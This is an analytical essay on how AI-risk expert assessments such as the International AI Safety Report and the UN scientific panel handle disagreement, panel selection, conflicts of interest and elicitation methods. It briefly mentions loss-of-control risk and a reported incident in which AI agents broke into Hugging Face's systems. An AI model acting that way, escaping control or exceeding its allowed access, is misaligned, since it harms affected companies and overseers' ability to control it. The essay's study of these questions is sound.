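# How large expert assessments handle disagreement about AI risk

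## What these assessments are and what the experts disagree about

An expert assessment is a report in which a commissioned group of experts judges the evidence on a subject for decision-makers. The experts mostly weigh published research rather than do their own, and they state what they think it supports and how sure they are. Governments have relied on such reports for decades in climate policy and medicine, and since 2023 they have also commissioned them on artificial intelligence (AI). Leading AI researchers disagree about whether the worst outcomes are likely, remote or impossible.

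### The bodies

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the British government's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The report focuses on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as chatbots do. It covers what such systems can do, what risks they pose and which techniques reduce those risks, but it makes no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the interim findings of 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), involved 96 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second with guidance from more than 100.

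In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel. The Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their remit is wider than Bengio's and covers benefits as well as risks, along with human rights, culture and the economy, but it excludes military uses. They published a preliminary report in July 2026, about three months after their first meeting, and must give the UN a new report every year.

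Both AI efforts can be compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, but volunteer scientists write its reports. Every six or seven years they assess the published research on the climate, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it, and condense the result into summaries for policymakers. More than 700 scientists worked on the most recent full cycle, which ended in 2023.

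A physics collaboration is a different sort of body, in which hundreds or thousands of physicists from many institutes run one experiment and publish as one group. ATLAS and CMS each operate a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, and each puts roughly three thousand names on a typical paper. They produce new measurements and do not give policy advice. Their best-known result is the discovery of the Higgs boson, which both announced in July 2012. They are relevant here because they have had to get many specialists to stand behind one claim, as every large assessment must.

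### What is in dispute

Experts on AI risk disagree about how fast AI will progress. In May 2024, some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. AI companies had made most of their gains by "scaling", or training models with ever more computing power and data. Bengio traced the disagreement to whether more scaling and refinements of known techniques would solve problems such as unreliability, or whether that would take new research breakthroughs.

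Evidence since then has counted against a slowdown, at least so far. Bengio added a note to the 2025 edition because, after the writing ended but before publication, OpenAI announced a model called o3. It did well on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Experts still disagree, and Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, continued progress at the current pace and a dramatic acceleration all plausible up to 2030.

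A second dispute concerns how likely the gravest harms are. The hardest case is loss of control, the risk that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio reported in 2024 that some experts found such scenarios implausible, some found them likely, and some saw a low-likelihood risk that deserves consideration because of its severity. These positions do not fall on a single scale, because only the third includes a judgement about how much a small chance of a terrible outcome should count. Individual estimates also differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey paper, cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

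LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree partly because of a third dispute, about how well society will respond. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where both men have appeared. LeCun argued that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and that a personal AI assistant will block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks mail. Yampolskiy argued that an existential failure allows no second chance. They agreed about the current state of the technology and that human extinction is unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

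In the interim report, Bengio and his co-writers wrote that different views on the risks often stem from different expectations about what society will do to limit them, how effective those steps will be, and how rapidly AI capabilities will advance. If so, disagreement about likelihood is largely a consequence of disagreement about society's response and the pace of progress. Someone who expects slow progress and competent regulators will arrive at a low probability without holding any unusual view about AI itself.

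The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* points to another source of disagreement. Respondents broadly saw AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and those least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because reading the safety literature makes people worry or because worried people are more likely to read it, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish the two.

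### Evidence, forecasts and values

It helps to sort disagreements by what could settle them. Some are about evidence, such as whether existing data show that AI has already caused job losses. Employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, whereas Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI read the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so part of the gap may come from which workers the researchers counted. Later in the same report, the members concede that current research doesn't support a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects. Better data could, in principle, settle the question.

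Other disagreements are about forecasts. The UN Panel's members found estimates of AI's economic effect that differ by a factor of ten or more. Conservative estimates put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain) at under 1% over ten years. Intermediate estimates have the whole economy 5% to 7% larger over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The Panel's report also describes a large exercise that collected forecasts from economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and people with strong forecasting records. Nearly all the disagreement was among experts who assumed the same pace of AI progress but disagreed about how labour markets would absorb it.

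Other disagreements are about values, which no measurement will settle. Koçak and colleagues give a clear example in AI companions, the chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, points to measured reductions in loneliness among users. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measurements, but he questions whether relief from an artificial partner counts as the good that people were after.

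Koçak and colleagues found that opposing sides rarely disagreed about current facts. On extinction and jobs, they disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, while values and definitions mattered more in the debate about companionship. Many opposing conclusions were compatible. Pairs of one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion were incompatible 82% of the time on existential risk, but only 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. The study covers what guests said on one podcast and makes no claim about their private reasons. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. Speakers left value premises unstated most often, so the method is weakest on values.

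LeCun and Yampolskiy can agree that extinction is unacceptable and still disagree about how much progress to give up to reduce a small probability of it. This is a more basic reason not to conclude that the extinction debate is purely technical. Bengio and his co-writers left the question of how much prudence to show towards risks that remain ambiguous to policymakers. An assessment can justifiably do this only if its description of the risk doesn't already contain a judgement about prudence, and the loss-of-control passage of 2024 suggests how easily one can slip in.

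Deep disagreement is disagreement that persists after experts have seen the same evidence, because they interpret it using different assumptions or models of the world. It is common in this field. Bengio described experts who read the existing evidence on risks such as AI-enabled attacks and loss of control and reached opposite views, with some placing the danger decades away and others within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* examines one such dispute. An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree, designed to find out why. The institute brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the threat AI poses to humanity over the next century. According to Koçak and colleagues, months of structured exchange yielded little convergence.

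### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for the disagreement to resolve is risky. The AI assessments describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio added in 2025 that a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible by the time proof arrived.

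The UN Panel's members adopted the term but changed its emphasis. Their executive summary mentions the danger that evidence will come too late, but not the harm that a premature rule might do. Neither group recommends a policy, but someone who read only that summary would lean somewhat more towards early action than someone who read Bengio and colleagues, who describe both risks.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because they judged the dilemma to be most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, but it means they have chosen to work on the questions where agreement is hardest to reach.

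### What "consensus" can mean

Consensus can mean at least three different things. It can mean unanimity, where every member of a group endorses every claim. It can mean broad agreement, where most members endorse most of the text and the rest can accept it. Or it can mean that nobody opposed the text strongly enough to stop it. Governments at the IPCC approve its summaries by consensus in this last sense, as diplomats usually do.

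The UN Panel says its report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". A stronger claim would be hard to believe, because forty people covered seven domains, from agriculture to child safety, in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and some sixty online. Few of them can have checked most of the claims. A lack of objections is even weaker evidence of what members believe, since they may stay silent out of agreement, deference or lack of time.

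Consensus among researchers is separate from consensus within a panel advising on an assessment. When Bengio wrote in 2024 of a "broad consensus" that current AI lacked the capabilities for loss of control, he was describing researchers in general. The same document also records an effort to reach consensus within the Expert Advisory Panel, the nominees of governments and international organisations who advise the Chair, and includes one member's reservations at the back. Panel members can all agree that researchers are divided, or disagree about how to describe a field even when most of its researchers agree.

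### One message or many opinions

However it is worded, a single agreed message can hide a disagreement that matters to the decision. On the UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the central warning is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". This is clear and usable, but a reader could not tell from it that the full report lists seven areas in which the members cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Averaging can hide even more. The midpoint between LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's is about 50%, which neither of them would accept.

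Listing every opinion has the opposite fault. Suppose a minister must decide whether to require safety tests before companies release new models. She learns that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some likely, and some unlikely but serious. She can find support in that list for whatever she already meant to do. It would help her more to know why the experts differ, especially if Bengio is right that they differ partly because they expect different things from governments. An expert may be unworried because he assumes she will require the tests. If she then decides against the tests because he is unworried, his reason for not worrying no longer holds.

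Physicists face a milder form of this problem because more data can settle their disagreements. In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS both reported a small excess of photon pairs that hinted at an unknown heavy particle, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain it. By the following August the two groups had several times as much data, and the excess had gone. Some questions about AI can be settled the same way. For example, testers can measure again next month whether a model finds flaws in software. But much of the risk that divides the experts concerns events that have not happened. For these, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A decisive observation might come only once the harm has occurred. The IPCC's task falls between these cases, because it must also describe a future that nobody has observed,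 but well-tested physics and a long record of measurements constrain its projections.

ATLAS and CMS also check each other. They use different detectors and separate teams, so a result that both find counts for more than one that either finds twice. Agreement between the two AI assessments does not add that kind of support, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, several of the same experts have worked on both, and the UN Panel's members cite the International AI Safety Report when they set out the evidence dilemma.

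## Choosing the panel and the question

An expert assessment includes only the disagreements that its contributors know about and think worth describing, so its content depends heavily on who picks them and what question they have to answer. Physics collaborations such as ATLAS and CMS barely have this problem, because physicists join through an institute, nobody vets them for their opinions, and the detector limits what they can investigate. An AI panel that leans one way on loss of control has no comparable check.

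### How experts get in

Governments pick most of the Expert Advisory Panel. Each of the 30 countries invited to Bletchley could nominate one person, as could the UN, the EU and the OECD. In July 2025 the panel advising Bengio had 31 members and two empty seats. More than half of the members worked for a government, a state agency or an international organisation. China's nominee was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan's was the chief technology officer of Sony, and the United States' was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Members' duties included promoting the findings in their own countries.

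This method guarantees a range of countries, but it produces a range of scientific opinion only by chance. The government or organization that nominates an expert also has more control over the seat than the expert does. Between January and July 2025, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, the OECD and the United States all replaced their nominees.

The Chair assembles the writing team, and governments don't nominate any of its members. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers for the 2026 edition. Nearly all work at institutions in North America or Europe, and about ten work for small organisations that specialise in AI risk, policy or forecasting, such as Apollo Research, SaferAI and Epoch AI. A chair would want these specialists because they know the literature well, but people who make a career of AI risk probably find it more serious than other computer scientists do. The survey described above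 linked familiarity with safety research to concern about catastrophe, so a chair who selects for familiarity will tend to select for concern as well, whether or not the concern is justified.

Bengio has offset this to some extent. His writers include Sayash Kapoor, and his senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, both Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to change society slowly. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, both prominent in warning of catastrophe, are also senior advisers. LeCun and Yampolskiy, who hold the extreme positions on catastrophe, are not on the 2025 or 2026 list of contributors. They may have declined or not been asked. The writers can still describe their positions, but neither man was there to object to an unfair description.

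The UN chose its panel through an open competition. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN Panel, the Secretary-General had to publish criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He had to consider expertise, range of disciplines, gender, region and countries' levels of technological development. He could not choose UN employees, or more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. According to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, the UN sought experts in ethics, governance and risk assessment as well as in machine learning and robotics. Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reported more than 2,600 applications for the 40 places. According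 to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them.

The competition produced a much wider mix of nationalities than Bengio's writing team has. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. Nationality is only a rough guide to background, though. Hoda Heidari, the member listed for Iran, was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when she helped write the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The members' disciplines are also more varied. At the United Nations briefing that launched the Panel's report, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs it with Bengio, said the members included physicists, doctors, economists and a philosopher.

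The UN's selection criteria don't cover opinions about AI, so the Secretary-General could have met them all with 40 people who agreed about loss of control, or with 40 who had never studied it. The IPCC's rules, by contrast, require those who select authors to aim for a range of scientific views as well as a balance of regions and genders.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his bloc wanted a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations but drew up the list himself. The Assembly then voted on all 40 names together, so no government could vote against just one expert. Ukraine abstained, and according to the United Nations'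 *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, its representative expressed "serious reservations" about the Russian expert, whom he linked to the management of a leading state-owned bank.

### The missing government

The United States is the only country that had a seat on Bengio's advisory panel in 2025 and none in 2026. In January 2025 its nominee was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department, replaced him after the change of administration, and the UK government still listed her that July. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a February post announcing the new edition, puts the number of nominating countries at 29 instead of 30.

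Bengio has confirmed that this was an American decision. He said US officials commented on earlier drafts and then declined to put their country's name to the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, and it is unclear whether officials objected to anything in the text.

Circumstantial evidence suggests that the United States was retreating from international bodies in general. It left the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. A year earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris AI summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025). On 12 February 2026, shortly after Bengio's second edition appeared, the American representative at the UN demanded a recorded vote on the UN Panel and called the body a "significant overreach". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes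 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The representative cited sovereignty and the UN's proper role, and according to the Inquirer, the United States also complained that the UN had chosen the members without transparency. Yet six months earlier, under the same US administration, the General Assembly had adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote.

The 2026 edition probably lost little expertise when the United States withdrew. American academics wrote much of it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. But it lacks the backing of the government with the most power over those companies. The UN Panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity, has lost no members to a government's withdrawal. Its two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, took their seats although their government had voted against the appointments.

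### Interests and money

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of bias can undermine a panel's report, however competent its members are. In AI, the obvious worry is ties to the companies that employ many leading researchers and control access to the most advanced models.

Bengio took no input from companies for the 2024 interim report. Fourteen companies reviewed the full 2025 report, and 18 reviewed the full 2026 report. OpenAI was a reviewer only in 2026. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese developer to review the 2025 report, and no Chinese company reviewed the 2026 report. In 2025 Bengio seems not to have allowed company employees to be senior advisers, since he noted that Pascale Fung had contributed before she took up her role at Meta. Governments could nominate anyone to advise him, and one of their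 nominees was a Sony executive.

A good argument for letting companies comment is that outsiders who write about AI systems without asking the developers will make avoidable mistakes. At the UN briefing, Ressa said that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and that everyone else gets what developers choose to share. But developers may also press for kinder wording.

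The UN went further and appointed company employees as members. Its *Panel Members* page lists the private sector among members' backgrounds, and Oweke counted four whose main job is at a large American technology company. A year earlier, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended a core committee with no direct ties to industry or government, and at most three industry-linked experts in any working group. The four cannot outvote the other 36 members, but they may be among the few able to judge a narrow technical claim.

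Candidates for the UN Panel had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The General Assembly specified that donations be made public but did not require the disclosures to be published.

In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had told the public too little about its funding and its members' interests. The Panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It gave no amounts or conditions, did not separate money from help in kind, and published no member's declaration of interests. The critics stressed that none of this is evidence that donors have influenced the Panel, but they objected that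 the public has to take its independence on trust.

They also questioned the Panel's independence from governments and the UN. Its staff sit in the UN's digital office, which has its own policy aims. Oweke reports that governments had been unwilling to put the staff there and wanted to draw on several UN agencies. Tucker and colleagues proposed pooled funding, a firewall between the scientists and the staff, and a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside.

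The critics have ties too. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. A note at the end of the article discloses both facts.

In September the accusations became more specific. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". This indirect link to the companies is weaker evidence of bias than a member's shares in OpenAI would be. By "conflicts", UN officials may have meant that members had hidden something, or only that members had interests which they declared and the UN managed. Published declarations would have made it easier to tell.

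Before the appointments, a UN official promised safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarised the briefing. The official also said that members would not be paid. Most of them must therefore earn a salary elsewhere, which gives them outside interests.

Tucker and colleagues compare how other bodies handle experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. The UN Panel also keeps declarations confidential, and Tucker and colleagues are calling for it to add a similar committee. Bengio and colleagues list each contributor's affiliation but include no declarations of interests.

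Of these models, the European Medicines Agency's suits AI best, because a confidential review depends on public trust in the reviewers and the AI bodies are too new to have earned much. The UN had more than 2,600 applicants for 40 places, so it could have filled its panel even if publication had scared off some good candidates, which is the usual objection.

A register of financial interests would not record intellectual commitments. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, and its work would matter less if the dangers proved small. Barring scientists for having published opinions would be absurd, because it would exclude all the best-informed people. The sensible remedy is to appoint people with opposing commitments, but the UN's criteria do not require that.

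### What the experts have to answer

Commissioners and chairs can also increase or reduce visible disagreement by changing the question. The 2025 International AI Safety Report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2026 edition left out when it narrowed its scope to "emerging risks". Researchers can test a hiring system for bias and count its errors, so experts on bias agree on many facts and argue mostly about what fairness requires. Experts on loss of control agree on far fewer facts, so a reader comparing the two editions might conclude that the field had become more divided, although much of the change could come from the choice of subjects.

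Bengio and colleagues expected the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to cover the broader concerns, but Tucker and colleagues doubt that it has. They say the Panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, covers the harms of existing systems in less depth, and never explains how it ranked its topics. They add that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members, whose integrity they do not question. The complaint is overstated for the full report, which has whole sections on human rights, child safety and unequal access. It is a fairer description of the publicity, since the warning at the top of the UN's web page is about safeguards falling behind capabilities.

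The Panel's mandate excludes military AI, a subject on which governments are bitterly divided, and this probably helped the resolution pass without a vote. The exclusion also leaves a strange gap in an account of loss of control, since armed systems are among those people most want to keep under control. According to Citizen Portal, the Secretary-General told reporters that weaponisation was a major concern and that the Panel should clarify which technologies are in use.

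At the UN briefing, Bengio defended the rule against policy recommendations, arguing that they would politicise the work. He said that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. The rule spares members from arguing about values, and 40 people from 37 countries could hardly have finished a report in a few months without it. But choosing which risks to study is partly a value judgement, and the rule does nothing to make that judgement explicit.

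In September 2026 the UN Panel published its first thematic brief, a short paper on a current issue. Oweke notes that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. It covered an incident in which AI agents run by OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the Panel treated the break-in mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not pursue the goals its developers intended. They see a failure of corporate oversight, for which the law already has remedies. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can be careless with a system that also behaves badly. But the choice of frame settled part of the disagreement before anyone weighed the evidence, because experts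 who start from alignment will look for technical fixes, while those who start from liability will ask who should pay.

Experts meeting in Singapore have agreed much more easily by answering a different question, namely what scientists should work on. A conference there in April 2025 produced the Singapore Consensus, and a second in May 2026 led to a new version. Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe the new version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, as a complement to the International AI Safety Report. It covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release and, new in 2026, preparing society for failures. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Casper and Mindermann report "a high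 level of expert agreement" on the priorities.

It is unusual for such a group to agree on anything, and a government deciding where to spend research money should take notice. But it should not treat the agreement as evidence about how large the risks are, because the contributors met to rank research problems and no one had to estimate the risks. An expert who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both want better tests for it. Casper and Mindermann argue that sharing such research puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage. Many contributors also do this kind of research and would gain if funders followed their advice, and people who think safety research is a waste of time were unlikely to attend a conference about it. The authors do make some claims about danger, such as calling AI behaviour that undermines human control an early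 warning of loss-of-control scenarios, which a sceptic like LeCun would dispute.

### The same people again

The International AI Safety Report, the UN Panel and the Singapore Consensus all express concern about control, but their contributors overlap, so this is not agreement among three independent expert bodies.

| Person | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
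|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Co-chair | Steering committee |
| Balaraman Ravindran | India's nominee, 2025 | Member | – |
| Hoda Heidari | Writer, 2025 | Member | – |
| Teresa Ludermir, Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior advisers, 2025 and 2026 | Members | – |
| Leslie Teo | – | Member | Contributor |
| Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior advisers, 2025 and 2026 | – | Steering committee |
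| Dawn Song | Senior adviser, 2025 | – | Steering committee |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead, 2025; adviser to the Chair, 2026 | – | Lead writer |
| Stephen Casper | Writer, 2025 and 2026 | – | Lead writer |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writer, 2025 and 2026 | – | Writing coordinator |
| Stephen Clare | Lead writer, 2026 | – | Contributor |
| Denise Wong | Singapore's nominee, 2025 | – | Contributor |

The Singapore Consensus is closely tied to Bengio's International AI Safety Report. Five of the 14 people on the Singapore steering committee have worked on the report, as have two of the three lead writers. The UN Panel is more separate. At least five of its 40 members have worked on the report, but most of the others appear in neither of its lists of contributors. The Panel's agreement with Bengio is therefore some independent support for his conclusions, though less than it would be if he did not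 co-chair the Panel. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the report's advisory panel, also heads the digital office that houses the UN Panel's staff.

The evidence that assessments share may matter more than the people they share. Members of the UN Panel rely on figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, as Bengio did in 2025. Anson Ho of Epoch AI helped to write both full editions of Bengio's report. Tucker and colleagues add that the UN Panel's claims about capabilities rest heavily on tests run by developers or groups close to them, although its members warn against letting developers assess their own systems. If one of those measurements is wrong, every assessment that uses it will be wrong in the same direction, however its members were chosen.

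The experts working on the international efforts plainly know each other's work, although the institutions may be moving largely in isolation from one another, as a July 2026 article at Tech Policy Press described them. The overlap helps the groups share definitions and avoid duplication. It also reflects how few people have followed the subject closely for long. The same article mentions a forthcoming Global South State of AI Safety Report, which could be a better test of the existing findings if its organisers recruit people who have not worked on the other efforts and look for evidence that Epoch AI and the developers did not supply.

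## Collecting individual judgements before the group agrees

A panel with a wide range of opinions can lose that range in its first meeting, because people change what they say once they have heard others. A chair who wants to know how far the members differ has to ask each of them privately, and record the answers, before discussion starts. Collecting experts' judgements by a fixed procedure, often as probabilities, is called elicitation. Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasts in their 2026 edition, and several research groups have asked thousands of people for their judgements about AI.

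### What discussion does to opinions

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Psychologists call this anchoring. A number from a respected colleague will probably sway people's estimates more than a meaningless one does.

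Anchoring would matter less if it made people's answers more accurate. Jan Lorenz and colleagues in Zurich tested this in 2011 by asking 144 students factual questions about geography and crime. When students saw each other's answers, their own became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

Panel members also know who the senior people are. Bengio is one of the most cited computer scientists alive, and a specialist in agriculture or child safety would have good reason to trust him on loss of control. But if six such members repeat his view, a reader will mistake one person's judgement for seven independent ones.

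Groups that lean one way tend to lean further that way after discussion, an effect known as group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate policy and two other political questions. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in private answers given afterwards, and views within each group became more alike. In the same way, a panel made up mostly of safety researchers could become more alarmed, and a panel of company engineers more complacent. Collecting private answers beforehand lets the chair see how much of the final agreement came from discussion, though it doesn't prevent the shift.

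### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American military research organisation. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and they answer separately. The facilitator then returns an anonymous summary of the answers and the arguments for them, and asks anyone whose answers are far from the rest to explain why. The experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing, usually after two to four rounds.

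In RAND's first experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their initial estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final estimates from 167 to 360. The experiment showed that the method makes experts converge, but nobody could check whether the final estimates were accurate.

Later evidence on accuracy is fairly good. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. But many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, a very different task from specialists estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Experts who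 see the group's median may also move towards it only to avoid defending their own answers, so a facilitator should publish the first round of answers as well as the last.

Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne designed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) partly to avoid this pressure. Each expert studies the question and privately records the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. The facilitator shows the group all the answers under code names. The experts then discuss them, mainly to find out whether they read the question the same way and whether anyone has evidence the others missed. Each expert makes a second private estimate, which doesn't have to agree with anyone else's, and the facilitator averages these second estimates.

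In 2018 Victoria Hemming, Burgman and colleagues tested the protocol by asking 76 participants in eight groups to estimate the outcomes of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and discussion improved both. The reef outcomes were known soon enough to score the estimates, but the answers to the largest questions about AI will not be.

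Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, took a different approach in 1991. His classical model assumes that some experts judge uncertainty better than others and tries to measure which ones do. Alongside the real questions, an analyst asks ten or twenty "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each seed question, experts give the three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

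These values divide the possible answers into four bins, and over many questions the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bins. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might have 5 in each. Cooke measures the mismatch with the formula

r = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

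where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the expected share in each bin and sᵢ the actual share. For the calibrated expert r is 0. For the overconfident one the sum is 0.5 ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.25/0.45), or about 0.51, which makes r about 20.4. A well-calibrated expert would score that badly by chance about once in 7,000 attempts, and this probability becomes the overconfident expert's calibration score. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, drops anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off, and uses the products as weights.

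Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the weighted combinations with equal-weighted ones in 33 professional studies, holding back some seed questions as a test. The weighted combinations did better in 26 of them. This is respectable evidence, but Cooke invented the method, and the result shows only that experts who do well on some seed questions do well on others. The IPCC has used the approach cautiously. Its 2021 sea-level projections drew on Cooke-style judgements from 22 ice-sheet specialists for a set of estimates that it rated low confidence.

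For AI risk, the main difficulty is finding seed questions. How well an ice-sheet specialist judges the last decade's melting plausibly indicates how well she will judge the next century's, but it is much less clear which question with a known answer resembles one about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute has data on this problem.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats, or superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate short-term predictions. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts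 and also arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The institute gave the main results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It defined a "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
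| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

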